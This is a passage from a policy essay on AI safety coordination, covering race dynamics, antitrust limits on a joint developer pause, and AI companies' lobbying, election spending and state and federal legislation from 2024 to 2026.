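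In the version in which every team knows the others' capabilities, suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore does better by undercutting the leader on safety whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level at which the leader still wins. If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.6. If the lead is only 0.1, the maximum is 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster.

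In this version, adding teams increases the danger because it narrows leads. If each team's capability is a random draw from the same range, the average gap between the best and the second best is a third of the range with two teams, a quarter with three and a seventh with six. The paper found that extra teams and extra enmity can both add to the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. Surprisingly, it also found that information adds to the danger, because teams that know they are close together cut more corners. Evaluators help a pact by reporting whether a company is keeping its promises, but they may speed up its rivals if they also reveal exactly how far along the company is.

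This supports the case for few firms, but it is little reassurance about the present market, where three companies are within a few months of one another. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which rivals copy responsible practices because recruits and customers like them. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race toward more powerful AI to set the example, and that this makes everyone else hurry too.

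### What antitrust law forbids

Economists developed the theory of repeated games partly to explain price-fixing cartels, and the same conditions that help a cartel keep prices high would help developers keep a safety pact. Both kinds of agreement are suspect under Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890, which bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade."

Courts judge most agreements between competitors case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal "per se", which means that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too. Felstead explains that a joint pause is on its face an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could treat it as an agreement to limit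 output.

Even a court that used the rule of reason might refuse to count safety as a benefit. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing to the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good, so an industry can't argue that it should be an exception.

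How much risk the companies would run depends on the design of the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, notifies the others, and resumes once it has dealt with the problem. The others pause work on similar models. Felstead goes through several versions of this:

| Version | Antitrust risk |
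|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one firm's failed test still holds back another's product |
| The developers sign a pact with one another | High, because it may be illegal automatically |

The low-risk version also does the least, judging by Anthropic's six weeks. Commitments, notices, checks and penalties would make a pact hold, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that there was an agreement.

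State attorneys general and customers can sue as well as the federal government, and customers often bring class actions on behalf of everyone who bought the product. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses, so if a jury found that a pause had cost customers $1 billion, the companies would owe $3 billion. Felstead argues that a company's top lawyer might advise against a pact even if it would probably survive in court, because the litigation could take years.

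The NSA's cryptography request avoided some of this difficulty because each company could answer the agency separately without promising anything to the others. But an official's request does not always protect companies from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved.

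### A safe harbor or a ruse

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably useful collaboration. OpenAI and Anthropic still tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the companies may have avoided testing unreleased models to keep from attracting regulators' attention.

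Felstead proposes a narrow safe harbor, a defined area in which companies can cooperate without fear of a lawsuit, and offers two ways for Congress to create one. The first is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for restrictions tied to a specific danger, under a process that is public, temporary and open to review. The second way is to follow the model of a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law.

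The agencies could also act without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. On February 23, 2026, the two agencies asked the public whether to write new guidelines, and several commenters asked for protection for AI labs that work together on safety. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a "business review", a statement on whether it objects to a particular plan.

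In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a narrow antitrust exemption that would let AI labs share information about threats. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). An exemption for sharing threat information would help developers warn one another about dangerous customers, but it would not let them agree to slow down.

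The companies then approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration suspected them of trying to protect their position against newcomers, as the headline shows. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Another American official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

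Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request "a ruse". They would rather organize the safety talks some other way until Washington has better leadership. Past safety claims give their suspicion some basis, such as AT&T's claim that rivals' telephones needed a protective device. An exemption for a slowdown could also shield the leaders from competition. If the three leading developers agreed not to train larger models for a year, they would save billions of dollars and keep their positions, while customers would face higher prices or worse products.

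Most of the antitrust experts on a politically diverse panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as quick answers to requests for a business review. One warned of the "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the companies' own behavior showed the need for regulation in advance. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

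Felstead and the opponents of an exemption disagree less than words like "ruse" suggest. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption either, and says the AI industry's concentration is a good reason to keep enforcing antitrust law. Federal guidance is probably enough for testing and for sharing threat information, but it isn't enough for a real slowdown because it doesn't bind states or private plaintiffs.

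Another weakness of an exemption is that it would permit a pact without requiring one. It would help developers that already want to slow down, but it wouldn't stop another developer from refusing and taking their customers. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model passes a specified danger threshold, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Amodei's November proposal goes in this direction by letting the government block both the release of a dangerous model and its use inside the company. Such a law would also bind unwilling developers, and officials rather than the companies would decide when the slowdown ended. However, Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

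American antitrust law gives competitors more freedom to lobby together than to agree on safety precautions. In a 1961 case between railroads and truckers, the Supreme Court held that competitors don't break the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for a law, even one meant to hurt their rivals. Six AI companies could therefore pool their money to defeat a safety bill without antitrust risk, but they would need a lawyer's opinion before agreeing to hold back a dangerous model.

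## AI companies in legislatures and elections, 2024 to 2026

Antitrust law lets AI companies campaign together, but since 2024 they have mostly campaigned against one another. Anthropic has backed state safety laws and funded groups that want more of them. Meta, OpenAI's president and some of OpenAI's investors have funded campaigns for lighter rules. If the capture argument is right about AI, the laws should have moved toward what the biggest companies wanted, in large part because of those companies.

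### Lobbying in Washington

Four companies with a large stake in AI rules reported spending these sums on federal lobbying:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.4 million | $26.3 million | $5.9 million (third quarter only) |
| Nvidia | $0.6 million | almost $5 million | $1.25 million (second quarter only) |
| Anthropic | $0.7 million | $3.1 million | $3.5 million (first half) |
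| OpenAI | $1.8 million | $3.0 million | $2.2 million (first half) |

The 2025 figures for Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI match a tally by the nonprofit Issue One, which Particle.news summarized in *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. The 2026 figures come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) and digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million on lobbying and Microsoft about $5 million, similar to earlier years.

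OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 23 percent more on lobbying in the third quarter than in the second, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). It put their combined third-quarter total at $7.5 million, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter. The companies' second-quarter figures above add up to only $4.4 million, so the source's growth rate is more useful than its totals.

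These lobbying sums are small for such large companies. If Anthropic lobbies at the same rate all year, it will spend about $7 million, or 0.01 percent of its annual run rate of $65 billion. That is half the average share that McCarty and Shahshahani found across American industry. Lobbying on AI has spread far beyond the companies that build it. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, 26 percent of the total, up from 11 percent in 2020. Lobbying firms took in almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, while OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million.

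Since spending is a poor measure of influence, the better test is what happened to particular laws.

### California's two bills

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made the developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophes. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and Elon Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, including one that removed most of the state's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt.

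| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and some modified versions | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on those whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish one and follow it |
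| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Computing providers | Must identify customers who buy enough power to train a covered model | No requirement |
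| Largest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties than SB 53. Under SB 1047, a company that had spent $500 million on computing to train a model could have faced a $50 million penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm. The maximum penalty under SB 53 equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

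SB 53 still imposes binding duties. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in models that only their own staff use. The White House's pre-release reviews mostly don't cover this internal use. A developer also breaks the law if it ignores its own published safety plan.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as its opponents wanted. He later signed SB 53, which they had not asked for but which left out the provisions they had fought hardest. OpenAI had urged him to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they signed up to federal or European safety arrangements. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before he signed it.

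Newsom gave a different reason for the veto, objecting that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, although a smaller model might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. This can't be the whole explanation, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and adds a test based on revenue. He also had political cover from opponents of SB 1047 outside the industry, including Nancy Pelosi, other California Democrats in Congress, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. After the veto, Newsom asked a panel that included Li for advice. Its June 2025 report recommended an approach based largely on transparency, which Wiener followed.

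The case for capture is incomplete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Policy moved toward what the industry wanted, and companies worked for the change, but experts with no stake in the companies disagreed about whether the public interest required audits and a release ban. It is more telling that SB 53 required little change from the leading companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published safety plans by the time it passed, so for them the law mainly made it harder to abandon their commitments.

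### What New York's RAISE Act lost

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its sponsors were Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the legislature's leaders had agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53.

The bill that passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law has no such ban. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The original bill covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models, while the amended law covers those with revenue above $500 million, which exempts a well-funded newcomer with few customers.

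New York kept one provision stricter than California's, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. It also added an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers, which the original bill did not include. The law takes effect at the start of 2027.

Industry groups had lobbied Hochul to weaken the bill, and she did. However, New York governors routinely demand amendments before signing bills, and matching California gave companies one standard instead of two. Hochul also signed a little over a week after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and a law that resembled California's was less exposed to such a challenge than one that stood alone.

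### The money behind the two sides

Bores then ran for Congress, and the campaign groups on both sides made the race their main contest.

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 and supports light regulation under a single national rulebook. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. It and its affiliated groups raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS (2026) reported.

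Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has a super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. The nonprofit announced in June that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic has given it $40 million and Dario Amodei $1 million, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. This condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

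Meta set up its own committees and reportedly put $65 million into them, mainly for state elections. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous online tracker, had found only $1.9 million of Meta's spending by June 22, but it may have missed some state campaigns.

Stan reports that in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's count of federal records puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator.

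The candidate Leading the Future spent money to defeat lost, and other legislators may think twice before writing a similar bill. But the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat didn't go to an opponent of regulation. The retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, had endorsed Lasher, which probably helped him a lot in a district Nadler had represented for decades. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate lost. According to Fortune (2026), this was the only race up to that point in which the two sides had directly opposed each other.

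### The November elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, but they became much more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Its largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Another group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, backed losing Republicans in the Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas Senate races, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado who lost his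 seat, but a candidate it had backed in an Alabama primary lost in November.

Super PACs can build impressive records by backing favorites, which may earn them some goodwill but doesn't change who sits in Congress. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, claimed to have picked the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

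The national result explains much of this. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans whom either AI network had backed lost along with their party. Voters were also angry about data centers, and Stan reported that they rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits this anger with helping Democrats in key races. Sam Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics wasn't working.

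The results don't show that voters support frontier safety rules. A data center raises the noise, water use and perhaps the electricity bills of particular towns, so its opponents are neighbors who can easily organize. The risk that a model escapes its developer's control is spread over everybody. As Olson's theory predicts, the public has so far fought hard over data centers and left frontier safety to the companies and a few donors.

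Losing elections doesn't end a super PAC's influence either. White observes that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from legislators' fear of it. Leading the Future finished the year with just over $20 million, enough to frighten a candidate in the next primary.

### Three attempts at federal preemption

Leading the Future's main goal is federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. OpenAI asked the Trump administration for something similar in March 2025. That May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

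The vote makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. A day earlier he had been close to a deal for a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians, but she withdrew. Many Republican governors and about 40 state attorneys general also objected. Opposition from the states was the main difference from the drug wholesalers' 2016 Act, which passed without a recorded vote. Preemption takes power away from 50 state governments, so they have a strong reason to fight it, and they have the lawyers and access to senators to do so.

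In November 2025, Republican leaders looked for another way to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress left the measure out of the annual defense bill.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order works only if judges agree with the lawsuits or states back down. SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

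AI companies wanted federal law to override state AI rules, and Trump's executive order was the closest they came to getting that. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political committee, which gave Trump a personal reason to listen. But Trump and his adviser David Sacks had long argued that state rules would slow the United States in its race with China, so they might have issued the same order without the gift.

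In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft AI framework that would preempt state laws for three years and write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The proposals have become less generous to the industry over time, from ten years of preemption with nothing in return to three years with some federal rules.

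By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, but Congress had passed neither a law preempting state AI laws nor a general safety law for frontier models. In September some House Democrats unsuccessfully asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differing state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard has become more likely. Both failures fit Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that existing policy is hard to change. That difficulty has protected state laws from the companies that dislike them and has also kept all the companies free of a federal safety law.

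### Europe's delay

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the amendment moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

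In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the EU AI Act. American technology companies and the Trump administration had also pressed for looser rules, and Sweden's prime minister and other European politicians supported a delay. There was also a practical reason for delay, because the bodies writing the technical standards were running late and companies would have had to obey the law before they knew in detail how.

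The delay of the high-risk duties is poor evidence that concentrated industries get the best treatment. Those duties fall on thousands of companies that sell or use AI, and this large, varied coalition with one simple request won the delay. The separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, a much smaller group that includes the frontier developers, went ahead, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026 as planned.

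### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

Critics say, in line with Stigler's theory of regulation, that companies asking for regulation are trying to shut out their competitors. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, making a similar point: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".

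The charge was strongest against SB 1047. The bill would have made developers responsible for some modified versions of their models, unless whoever modified them had spent more than $10 million doing so. This hardly matters to a company that keeps its model on its own computers, but an open-weight developer can't control what others do with a published model. A ban on releasing dangerous models is also harder on open-weight developers, because they can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. Meta, then the leading American open-weight developer, had good commercial reasons to fight the bill, but its objection also concerned the small companies and university researchers that build on open models.

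The critics' case is much weaker against SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai took in about a fifth of that in 2025. A startup below the threshold pays almost nothing to comply. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company just over the threshold would spend 1 percent of its revenue on it, and Anthropic would spend less than 0.01 percent. That burden is uneven but too small to keep a serious rival out.

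The charge that safety rules protect the leading AI companies doesn't fit their behavior well either, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Each may still prefer no rules to rules that would help it. Preempting state laws could also help small companies more than large ones, because a startup can't afford lawyers for 50 different sets of rules. AT&T's Bell bill would have left small rivals facing 50 regulators, and the largest AI companies have mostly asked for the reverse.

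But a law light enough to spare small rivals usually does little about danger. The provisions that could stop a reckless release, such as outside audits and bans on dangerous models, cost the most to comply with and fall hardest on newcomers and open-weight developers. Anthropic's more recent proposals, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves AI, would be much stricter than SB 53. A slower race benefits whoever is ahead, so the suspicion of self-interest will be more reasonable if Congress takes up these proposals. A revenue threshold would address part of that concern, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model, which was Newsom's objection in 2024.

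Whatever Anthropic's motives, its break with the rest of the industry has helped legislators. When companies warned that a safety law would be unworkable, lawmakers could point to a frontier developer that said it could comply. Until the FCC let competitors in, it had no such company to cite against AT&T's claim that rivals' telephones would damage the network. The split also puts money on both sides of the debate. By late June, groups favoring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections and their opponents $22 million, according to figures in Fortune. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but this was not true of elections.

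However, most of the known money on the safety side comes from one company, Anthropic. In Olson's terms, Anthropic gains enough from safety rules, or cares enough about them, to pay for the campaign almost alone. If its interests changed, or shareholders objected after a stock market listing, the campaign would lose its largest known donor and legislators would hear mainly from the other side. Anthropic also has the most influence over what its allies ask for, and a company naturally thinks its own practices are the most sensible ones to require of others.
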